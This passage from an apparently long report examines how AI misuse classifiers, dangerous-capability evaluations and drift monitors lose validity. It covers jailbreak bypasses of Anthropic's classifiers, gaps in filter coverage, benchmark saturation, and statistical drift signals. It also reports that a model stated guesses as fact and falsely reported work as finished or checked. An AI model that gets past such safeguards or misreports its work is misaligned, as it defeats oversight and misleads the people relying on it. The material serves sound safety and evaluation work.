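Fable 5 shows how quickly a developer may have to replace a filter. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, the US government responded to the Amazon report with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July with the new classifier in place. Even weekly tests would not have prevented the suspension.

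The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from recognizing the technique better and how much from stricter blocking. The classifiers were already cautious at launch, when thezvi estimated that Fable 5's safeguards triggered on around 5% of an ordinary user's queries.

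The company argued that the bypass was minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and because the technique had only worked on requests inside the safety margin, which were probably harmless. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find it. Such a score would help an operator decide whether a newly reported jailbreak needs an emergency update or can wait for the next scheduled retraining.

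### Changes in the protected model

When the protected model changes, the need to repeat the validation is clearest for filters that read activations. A simple one computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations for a prompt, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a more elaborate detector that also relies on the protected model's hidden representation. When the developer trains a new model, the same prompt produces a different h, and the old w no longer picks out harmful prompts. If the new list has a different length, the filter cannot run at all. If the length is the same, the filter will still produce scores, but they may mean nothing. The developer can keep the labelled prompts, but has to run them through the new model, learn w and b again and repeat the validation.

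Filters that read text will run unchanged on a new model, which makes it easier to forget to re-test them. But an output filter has to judge the new model's answers, which are written in a different style and perhaps with more technical detail. The prompts change as well. Piet and colleagues note that as developers train models to resist known jailbreaks, people switch to jailbreaks that still work. Replacing the model can therefore speed up the drift in attacks.

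A classifier's error rate can also change as prompts get longer. PromptGuard reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so Piet and colleagues split longer prompts into segments and used the highest score. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would have 196 segments. If each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁶, or about 18%. A false alarm rate measured on short prompts therefore does not apply to a model that accepts whole books or code repositories. The filter could also miss a request whose harmful meaning is spread over several segments.

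New tools create new kinds of misuse. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people create and distribute spam, and developed new ways to detect this. Fable 5's launch also required broader classifier coverage. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of the model's classifiers as an extension of earlier ones "with extra coverage".

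Some traffic may bypass a filter altogether. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Testing the classifiers' miss rate would not have revealed this gap, so operators also have to check which traffic reaches the filter.

A better model can also be better at monitoring itself. 凤凰网 reports that in Anthropic's tests of self-assessment on models of four sizes, the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. But a built-in monitor changes with the model, so the developer has to measure its detection rate again at every release. A developer that moved users to a smaller, cheaper model could lose much of its monitoring even if the rules stayed the same.

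### A paused release

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause, in November 2026, delayed some launches. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

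This pause is separate from the six-week delay in Johnson's headline. That delay applies to the initial training of the company's next model and is mainly meant to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The release pause has no fixed length and depends on the classifiers.

Johnson gives no miss rates, so it is unclear whether the classifiers had become less accurate or the standard had risen. Amodei's wording suggests that the standard was at least part of the reason. A miss rate can become too high without changing if the standard rises. For example, if each successful misuse of a new model would do five times as much damage, the miss rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.2% to keep the expected damage the same, assuming equally many attempts. Re-testing the old classifier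 on the old traffic would still give 1%, which would not show the operator that the classifier was no longer good enough.

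## How quickly capability evaluations saturate

To rule out a dangerous ability, developers test a model on an easier task that any model with that ability should be able to do. For example, a model that could run an AI research project on its own should also be able to speed up a short training program. A model that fails at this probably can't run the project, but the developer learns little if it succeeds, since many models can speed up a training program but can't run a research project.

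A near-perfect score on a saturated test can't rule out the danger, though it doesn't prove that the danger exists. A low score can still rule it out, however old the test is, if the test is valid and the testers gave the model a fair chance to succeed.

A fair test of a model's capability requires giving it good tools. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports results on a task where models speed up low-level code. The company equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, and 427-fold with an experimental one. A tester who had tried only the standard scaffold would have placed the model below the eight-hour mark, when it could pass the 40-hour mark.

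Giving a model a fair chance also means giving it enough attempts. A model that completes a task 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.74¹⁰), so ten failures can't rule out a success rate that high.

### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the ceiling and statistically indistinguishable. They call it stagnation when the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, because a new kind of model might separate them again. They use the highest score so far as the ceiling, so in practice their index measures only how tightly the top scores bunch together.

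The index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, both written as fractions:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, and R is the gap measured in standard errors. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

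The number m would normally be the number of test items, n. They use √n instead, because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise seem almost immune to saturation. This choice matters a lot. For a benchmark with 400 items and top-five scores running from 0.92 down to 0.88, the results are:

| | Reduced sample size (m = 20) | Full sample size (m = 400) |
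|---|---|---|
| SE | 0.095 | 0.021 |
| R | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| S | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Label | High | Low |

### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in their model reports. They found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend is not statistically significant, and even if it is real, age is a poor guide to when a benchmark needs replacing. Replacing every benchmark at two years would be too late for more than two in five of the newer ones, and it would discard many older ones that are not yet saturated.

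The study also can't show how long a benchmark takes to saturate, because it measured each one only once. It may have excluded some of the benchmarks that saturated fastest. A benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and one that saturated quickly might have fallen out of use before it did.

Akhtar and colleagues found that age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they considered all the benchmark properties together. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated. If the benchmark in the example had 10,000 items and the same scores, m would be 100 and the index would fall from 0.84 to 0.41. A larger test measures small differences more precisely, but the finding about size doesn't show that models would take longer to reach the test's ceiling.

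Private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reveal even a fairly large difference. Secrecy could plausibly have little effect, because it keeps the answers out of training data but models can also reach the ceiling by getting better at the task. Multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks did not differ much in saturation either. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

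### The index as an alarm

The index is better for deciding which of several tests to replace first than for deciding whether a particular test needs replacing, because its value depends on which sample size is used. In the example above, the index passes a replacement threshold of 0.7 with the reduced sample size but not with the full one. Akhtar and colleagues found the same problem across their 60 benchmarks. Switching from √n to n left the ranking largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

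The lower index in the example, 0.03, is also misleading, because it counts as low saturation even though a standard significance test could not separate the best model from the fifth-best. Its R of 1.89 is just under 1.96, the usual cutoff for 95% confidence. With the full sample size, any index above about 0.02 means the top five are statistically indistinguishable. An operator who uses the index should fix m in advance, recalculate the index for the same test at each release, and check R as well.

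The index ignores how high the scores are, which is a more basic problem for a safety claim. If the top five models scored between 2% and 5% on a 400-item test, the index would be 0.76, which counts as high saturation. But a developer needs scores that low to rule out a dangerous ability.

A test can also stop supporting a safety claim long before models reach its maximum score. Human experts average 22.1% on a virology test that Anthropic uses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 59% in July 2026. The test can still measure further progress, but neither score can rule out expert-level knowledge. An alarm for a dangerous-capability test should therefore depend on how close the best model is to the score above which the test can no longer rule out the capability.

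### Anthropic's tests by release

Anthropic's system cards let readers follow individual tests from one model to the next. Anthropic published cards for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview on April 7, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, Opus 5 on July 24, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

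| Area | Test | When it stopped being useful | What Anthropic relied on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybench | February to April 2026 | CyberGym, browser exploits, simulated networks |
| Cybersecurity | CyberGym | July 2026 | Harder exploit tests, simulated networks |
| Biology | Older automated tests | By April 2026 | Expert testing, trials with biologists |
| Biology | Virology tasks and questions | By April 2026 | Expert judgement, team exercises |
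| AI research | Automated research tasks | February to April 2026 | Staff survey, examples of mistakes, a composite index |

### Cybersecurity

Cybench contains 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Opus 4.6 got its near-perfect score with thirty tries at each. A model that solves a challenge one time in ten has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in thirty tries (1 − 0.9³⁰), so this scoring method saturates early. It still makes sense for a safety test, since an attacker can also try repeatedly. In April, Anthropic reported that it had tested Mythos Preview on 35 of the challenges, and that the model solved every one on all ten tries. Anthropic did not run Cybench for Mythos 5.

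CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 tasks. The model gets a description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce it. A harder test asks models to write working exploits for bugs in version 147 of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic's June card and its July card allow this comparison:

| Model | CyberGym | Working Firefox exploits |
|---|---|---|
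| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | Not run | 52.4% |

CyberGym was still useful when Opus 4.6 scored 67% on it, but Anthropic considered it saturated and dropped it in July, about five months later. The two Mythos models' scores differed by only 0.7 percentage points, well within the noise, while their success rates at writing Firefox exploits differed by almost 18 points. CyberGym could still separate weaker models, however. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 is about four standard errors.

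A plateau at 84% doesn't necessarily mean that models have mastered the skill being tested. Some of the unsolved tasks may be faulty, as Akhtar and colleagues note of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

The Firefox results changed much more suddenly. In earlier work with Firefox's developer, Mozilla, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Two months after the Opus 4.6 card, Mythos Preview succeeded in most of its attempts. A developer who had concluded from the earlier result that its models could not write browser exploits would have been wrong one major release later, without first seeing scores rise gradually.

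The Firefox test is also smaller than it looks. It has 250 trials, five for each of 50 types of crash, but almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs. This supports Akhtar and colleagues' decision to discount the number of test items, although nothing suggests that the square root is the right discount here. Mythos Preview still beat earlier models when Anthropic ran a second version without those two bugs.

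Tests that award partial credit can stay useful for longer. ExploitBench divides the work of exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 steps. Mythos 5 completed 78% of them on average, and Opus 5 completed 70%. Another test, based on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, gives a low grade for crashing a program and the top grade for taking control of it. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 crashed almost the same share of targets (79.4% and 80.0%), but the top grade still separated them, with Opus 5 earning it on four targets and Mythos 5 on 13.

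Anyone who tracks these scores across cards also has to check for errors. The June card reports that Opus 4.8 scored above zero on 61.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, while the July card gives 38.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the July figure is probably the share of targets on which the model scored nothing. A reader who relied on the July figure would think Opus 5 had improved on Opus 4.8 by 41 percentage points instead of 18.

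In July, Anthropic added two more tests. ExploitGym has 869 known vulnerabilities and a time limit. CyScenarioBench, by the security company Irregular, simulates multi-stage attacks, and its questions are private. Averaged over attempts, Mythos 5 solved 47.0% of the nine scenarios Anthropic used, and Opus 5 solved 33.7%. Both scores leave room for improvement, but they are too high to rule out much cyberattack capability.

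### Biology

By April, Anthropic had stopped reporting the biology tests that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, had saturated. It kept the virology questions and two long virology tasks, on which it considers a score above 0.80 notable.

| Model | Long task 1 | Long task 2 | Virology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
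| Opus 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Mythos 5 scored below the threshold on the first long task, but Anthropic did not treat this as evidence of lower risk. The model wrote shorter answers that often skipped small steps the scoring guide gives credit for, and near a threshold, a change in writing style can affect the result more than a change in ability.

Anthropic now gets its main evidence from trials in which people use the model. In one trial, biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol involving a virus, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Participants averaged 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, so the trial still provided rule-out evidence in April. Another improvement of the same size would bring the average to 2.0, just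 above the threshold. The trial is not among the evaluations listed for Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 was instead used in an exercise on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each of six teams had one biologist and one person skilled at using AI. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams with one. According to Anthropic, this was the strongest single sign that the model might replace scarce experts, the ability its CB-2 threshold describes. But with only six teams, the top two would both have lacked a specialist one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good.

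Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, while calling this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It relied mainly on experts who found that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The experts' assessment is still a kind of rule-out evidence, but outsiders can't easily check it, and it may be hard to repeat because other experts might set a different standard for originality.

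Anthropic ran no trials with people for Opus 5 because it judged Mythos 5 to be stronger in biology. The automated tests could not establish this, since Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on several of them. Anthropic instead cited Opus 5's weaknesses, such as excessive self-checking, and an experiment in which the models had 24 hours to plan a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and the other none.

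Three runs are weak evidence for ranking two models. They mattered here because automated tests are supposed to show, at low cost, which models need an expensive trial. Once those tests no longer separate the strongest models, the developer has to rely on judgement even to decide whether to run the trial.

Low scores aren't always informative, either. On the DNA-screening test that Anthropic plans to drop, Mythos 5 succeeded on 2 of 10 targets and Opus 5 on 7 of 10. A target counted as a success if any design worked and got past at least one screening method. Anthropic has doubts about whether this test reflects real-world success, so even the lower score can't rule out the dangerous ability. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most capable model yet, so it could not base its judgement that the model was still below CB-2 on a comparison with a stronger earlier model.

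### AI research

Anthropic tests its models' ability to do AI research with automated tasks whose thresholds are expressed in hours of human work. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the thresholds in February. In April, Anthropic said the tasks no longer provided evidence that its models were below the level of concern, and it kept reporting the results only to compare models.

An occasional failure on a saturated set of tasks gives no reason to think that the set can rule out dangerous ability again. For example, Opus 5 set records on other tasks but missed the threshold on a forecasting task that Mythos Preview had passed. That failure is evidence about the model's consistency.

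The old scores were also less comparable than they seemed. One test asks models to speed up the training of a small language model, and its results varied because the computers running it had different processors. Anthropic fixed this in June and repeated the test on all its recent models. Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42-fold to 61-fold and Opus 4.7's from 35-fold to 51-fold, though neither model had changed. Without the re-run, Mythos 5's 70-fold speedup would have looked like a much larger advance over Mythos Preview.

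#### Surveys and examples of mistakes

Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had after the February survey, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

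Such a survey can draw on weeks of real work, which no short test includes. However, there were few respondents, and they worked for the company whose model they were judging. Following up only when the answers seem too high would also bias the result.

In June, Anthropic instead published examples of mistakes. It used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 for problems a competent employee would avoid. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. The card gives these examples as a significant reason for concluding that the model can't replace researchers.

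The mistakes are informative, but there is no comparable count of mistakes by human staff. A model might also greatly speed up research while making errors that people catch. The examples are therefore stronger evidence that the model can't replace the company's researchers than that it isn't speeding up their work.

#### A composite index

To measure whether AI progress is speeding up, Anthropic adapted an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. If that number isn't rising faster across successive models than it did before, AI is probably not accelerating AI research much. Anthropic's threshold for concern is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress.

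The first published result could not rule this out. As of April, the index had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts split the data into earlier and later periods. Anthropic then interviewed the researchers responsible for the gains and concluded that the gains came from human work. It called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive, and it gave outside reviewers more information.

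Even a clearer result would not have settled the question, because the index measures the progress that led to a model. Any acceleration that Mythos Preview caused would appear only in later models.

Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in June, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that progress had not accelerated further, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4. That is more than three times as wide as the gain, so the data fit a wide range of trends. By July, Opus 5 had scored 162.1, with an even wider interval.

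Combining benchmarks into an index doesn't stop them from saturating. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure it precisely. The index can show that a new model is better than an old one long after any single benchmark can no longer do so, but its scores become less certain for the newest models, which are the ones people need to make decisions about.

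### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually at a larger share of shorter ones.

A time horizon has no ceiling in principle, because testers can always add longer tasks, but measuring it requires tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes nearly every task, the result shows only that its horizon is longer than most of them. Adding longer tasks is slow because someone has to design each one and estimate or measure how long a person needs to complete it. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and the next model may be able to complete that task.

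METR reached a similar limit when it tested Mythos 5 before release. According to the METR report quoted in Anthropic's card, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but failed to find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound through testing alone.

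METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread complex instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task, and it also considered earlier trends and information from Anthropic. METR's view is more independent than a survey of Anthropic's own staff, but it is also a judgement, and METR said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

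### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps to reach a goal, such as stealing data. The table shows results that the institute shared with Anthropic.

| Range | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network with weak security) | Completed 6 of 10 attempts | Completed 8 of 10 attempts |
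| Doing Life (similar, with basic defences) | Reached step 21 of 23 | Reached step 22 of 23 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Not completed | Not completed |

The Last Ones can no longer rule out an attack on a small, poorly defended network, since Mythos Preview also did about as well as Mythos 5. By June, the institute had added Doing Life, and the best models were already within a few steps of finishing it. Even a full solution would not show that a model could successfully attack a well-run company, because none of the ranges has people actively defending it. The ranges are therefore better for ruling out danger than for proving it, but they cannot rule it out once models saturate them.

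The newer models did not complete Cooling Tower, which appears to be the exception, but Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Abilities therefore don't always grow from one release to the next. A developer can't assume that a new model has an ability because its predecessor did, or that it lacks one because it scored lower on one test.

Cooling Tower may also show how an early failure can mislead. In April, Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete a range simulating industrial equipment, and that its performance was still improving at the highest token limit tested. The card doesn't name the range. If it was Cooling Tower, the failure reflected the early version or the token limit, and someone who relied on that result would have ruled out an ability the model turned out to have.

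### Other developers

A test that one developer's models have saturated may still be useful for another's. On ExploitBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 34% of the steps in June, less than half of Mythos 5's 78%. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 trailed both Mythos models on its expert-level tasks, although GPT-5.5 was the strongest fully public model in that comparison. Mythos 5 nearly saturated the Firefox test, but Opus 4.8, from the same company, succeeded in only 8.8% of trials.

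A developer with a weaker model could therefore use tests that the leading company has retired, as long as it gives its own model equally good tools and as many attempts. Shared tests make this easier to check. Researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic helped to build ExploitGym, so each company could report results on the same 869 vulnerabilities. But the comparison would hold only for the models tested, and a single new release can change it. In Anthropic's results, the share of successful Firefox exploits rose from 8.8% for Opus 4.8 to 52.4% for its successor, Opus 5.

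## Signs that a deployed classifier is drifting

An operator hears about false alarms from the people whose messages or apps the filter blocked. Misses rarely lead to complaints, because an attacker has no reason to report one and an editor who accepts an AI-written abstract may never find out. In several time-ordered studies, including those on Android malware in *LAMDA* and on images from X, misses rose while false alarms stayed flat or fell. Nakajima and Mizuno's pooled text detectors flagged about 1% of human-written abstracts regardless of how many model versions they covered, even when they missed more than half of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

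The number of flags can stay almost the same while a filter misses far more harmful prompts. In the earlier chatbot example, the filter at the middle threshold flags 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 of 100,000 harmless ones each day. Suppose a new jailbreak cuts the detection rate from 95% to 48%, and its popularity doubles the number of harmful prompts to 2,000. The filter now flags 960 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. The daily total has gone from 1,950 to 1,960, and 49% of the flags are still correct, but misses have risen from 50 to 1,040.

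Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) show in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* how a classifier can miss more malware over time without flagging more harmless apps. They trained DREBIN on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years. DREBIN adds up a weight for each feature of an app and flags the app if the total is zero or more. The average score of harmless apps stayed almost constant, below zero, while the average for malware fell steadily and dropped below zero after ten months. About 100 of the 465,608 features caused most of the decline. Some, such as commonly used web addresses, had been signs of a harmless app and became more common in malware. Others had been signs of malware and were disappearing from it. Because both changes were in malware, they didn't affect the scores of harmless apps.

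The false-alarm rate sometimes rises, as it did when a retrained image detector processed real photographs from an unfamiliar source. A rise is therefore worth investigating, but a steady rate is not evidence that the filter still works.

### Changes in scores and inputs

The simplest signal that needs no labels is a change in the distribution of the classifier's scores. The operator saves the scores from the validation period and compares them with recent ones, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference between the two periods in the share of items below any given score. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

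The statistic works well when a change affects much of the traffic, but poorly when harmful items are rare. If harmful items make up 1% of traffic and only their scores change, the statistic cannot exceed 0.01. The operator would need about 37,000 items from each period to distinguish a gap that small from chance, and an ordinary change in what harmless users ask could easily produce a larger gap.

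A count of the items that score just below the threshold is more sensitive to the decline that Angioni and colleagues found, because malware passes through that range as its scores fall. The count will not reveal an attack that scores as clearly harmless from the start.

Operators can also compare current inputs with earlier ones. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's Android apps in their dataset with those from 2013, calculating the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for each feature. For call-graph features, the average rose to 0.14 by 2025. But harmless apps had changed more than malware, so an alarm based on this average would have responded largely to ordinary software development.

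A classifier can also become wrong while its inputs stay the same. Yu, Abraham and colleagues (2017), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing*, give an example with two classes of points on a plane. The points occupy the same positions in both periods, but the line that separates the classes has rotated, so monitoring the positions alone would not detect the change. The same thing happens to a safety classifier when the developer changes the definition of harm while users keep sending the same prompts.

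### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value measures how unusual an item is for the class that the classifier has assigned to it. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, used such values to identify ageing malware detectors, with the aim of raising a warning well before performance degrades. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled items as a calibration set and do not train the classifier on them.
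2. Give each one a score α that is higher the less typical it is of its class. For a linear classifier such as DREBIN, the items closest to the boundary between the classes get the highest α.
3. Calculate the same score, α*, for a new item, and compare it with the calibration items of the predicted class:

p = (number of those items with α ≥ α*) / (number of those items)

4. Withhold the prediction if p is below a threshold set for that class.

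Suppose the classifier labels a new app harmless, and only 10 of 500 harmless calibration apps are at least as unusual. The app's p-value is then 0.02, and a system with a threshold of 0.05 would send it to an analyst. As long as new apps resemble the calibration set, about 5% of them will have a p-value below 0.05. If that share rises to 15%, the operator knows, without labelling any new apps, that something has changed.

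The original test of *Transcend* made drift easier to detect than it would be in practice, because it combined two separate malware collections. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with apps from a single archive. They trained DREBIN on apps from 2014, set thresholds that withheld under 15% of predictions on the calibration data, and tested on the next four years. The original procedure retrains the classifier once for every training item, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time. They replaced it with faster versions, the quickest of which took 11.5 hours. The table shows the Area Under Time for F1 over the 48 months.

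| Calibration method | All predictions | Kept, using p-values | Kept, using raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out part of the data | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ten held-out batches | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Vote of ten classifiers | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Withholding predictions based on the classifier's own probabilities helped little or not at all. It is surprising that p-values worked so much better, because for a linear classifier both measures come from the app's distance to the boundary. The p-value's advantage must therefore come from the comparison within each class or from how the thresholds were chosen.

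With the first two methods, the withheld predictions had an F1 of zero in every month, so the classifier would have caught none of the withheld malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that all the withheld predictions would have been wrong, but F1 ignores harmless apps that the classifier correctly labels harmless. Analysts may still have had many harmless apps to check.

A rising share of withheld predictions is a warning sign. The share began near the calibration level and rose slowly each year. In a separate test on Windows malware, it jumped in the sixth month, when a large amount of unfamiliar malware arrived. But a small rise can accompany a large loss in performance, since DREBIN without this safeguard became worse than random in under a year. The thresholds also have to stay fixed for the share to show drift. Herzog and colleagues reset theirs every month to keep the analysts' workload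 at a set number of apps, but a moving threshold would hide much of a slow increase in unusual apps.

The calibration set also has to represent the traffic. DroidEvolver, another Android detector, compares each app with a small store of earlier ones. When Barbero and colleagues tested it, it rejected more correct predictions than it kept, probably because the store was too small to be representative.

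#### Confident errors

Malware whose features look like those of an ordinary harmless app can escape detection by p-value, because the classifier labels it harmless and its p-value is high, as it is for any app typical of that class. Other confidence measures have the same weakness. Herzog and colleagues tested ten Android detectors and four versions of the Barbero method on apps from 2021 to 2024. One detector, CADE, measures how far an app lies from the centre of its class in the training data, on the assumption that misclassified apps lie far from that centre, but its errors were concentrated among apps at ordinary distances.

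Withholding the least confident predictions lowered F1 on the remaining predictions for most of the ten detectors. It raised F1 for all four versions of the Barbero method, which supports the use of p-values, but their monthly F1 still declined over the test. The detector with the highest F1 was never the one whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones, so an operator who wants to use confidence as a warning has to test it separately from accuracy.

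### Disagreement between detectors

An operator can run two or more detectors on the same traffic and track how often they disagree. Kamol and colleagues trained one detector on each of their three feature types, using apps from 2013, and measured agreement in later years with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the average share of detector pairs that agree on an app, and E is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It fell from 0.768 in 2014 to below zero in 2024. In 2024 and 2025, the detector based on runtime features disagreed with the other two on about 30% of apps.

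Kappa also falls when detectors flag fewer items, even if they agree just as often. Suppose three detectors agree on 800 of 1,000 apps and split two to one on the rest, so A is about 0.87. Kappa is 0.68 if 30% of all their votes are "malicious" (E = 0.58), but 0.09 if only 8% are (E = 0.85). Part of the decline that Kamol and colleagues found could therefore reflect fewer flags. An operator should plot the share of items on which detectors disagree beside kappa.

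Disagreement between detectors can expose an attack that changes some traces but not others. It does not show which detector is right, since the outlier may be the only one that detected a new attack. Detectors trained on the same data can also fail together. When trained only on past versions, Nakajima and Mizuno's RoBERTa and word-frequency detectors must have given the same wrong label, human, to at least 94% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

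Detectors that use different kinds of evidence, such as the jailbreak monitor and the prompt detector built by Piet and colleagues, are more likely to disagree when one fails.

### Distance between generators

The signals so far depend on traffic that has already arrived. For a detector of AI-generated text, an operator can instead measure how much a new model's writing differs from that of older models on the day of its release. Nakajima and Mizuno did this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). They counted how often each word appeared in a version's rewrites and divided by the total, which gives a distribution P for one version and Q for another. Then

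JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

D(P‖M) = Σ P(w) · log₂[P(w) / M(w)], summed over all words w

The JSD is 0 if two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose that there are only two words, "show" and "underscore". The old model uses them 90% and 10% of the time, and the new one uses each half the time. M is then 70% and 30%, and

D(old‖M) = 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168

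D(new‖M) = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.126

The JSD is the average of the two, about 0.147.

The 23 versions form 253 pairs. For each pair, Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on each version, tested it on the other and averaged the two detection rates. The rank correlation between this average and the JSD was −0.85, so detectors tended to transfer less well between versions whose vocabularies differed more. The pairs are not independent, because they share only 23 versions, but when the researchers shuffled the version labels 10,000 times, no shuffle produced a correlation as strong.

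Adjusting for the time between releases changed the correlation only to −0.79, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because newer models differ more from old ones in both vocabulary and detectability. The correlation was −0.92 for pairs of models from the same company and −0.74 for pairs from different companies. In smaller experiments with two other rewriting prompts, it weakened to −0.66 and −0.73, compared with −0.81 for the original prompt at the same scale.

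This is only an association, and nobody has yet tested it on future releases. An operator would need a JSD cutoff for re-testing, and one chosen to separate GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer from the other releases might not work for the next release. Small samples also inflate the JSD, because rare words appear by chance in one sample and not the other. Comparisons should therefore use samples of similar size.

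An operator with a sample of the new model's text could test the detector more directly by running it on the sample and counting the misses. The JSD is most useful when an operator has to choose which of many new releases to test first, or when a commercial detector charges per document. But it should be measured from the detector's own training data, which vendors rarely publish. Pangram still recognised GPT-5's text despite a large change in vocabulary.

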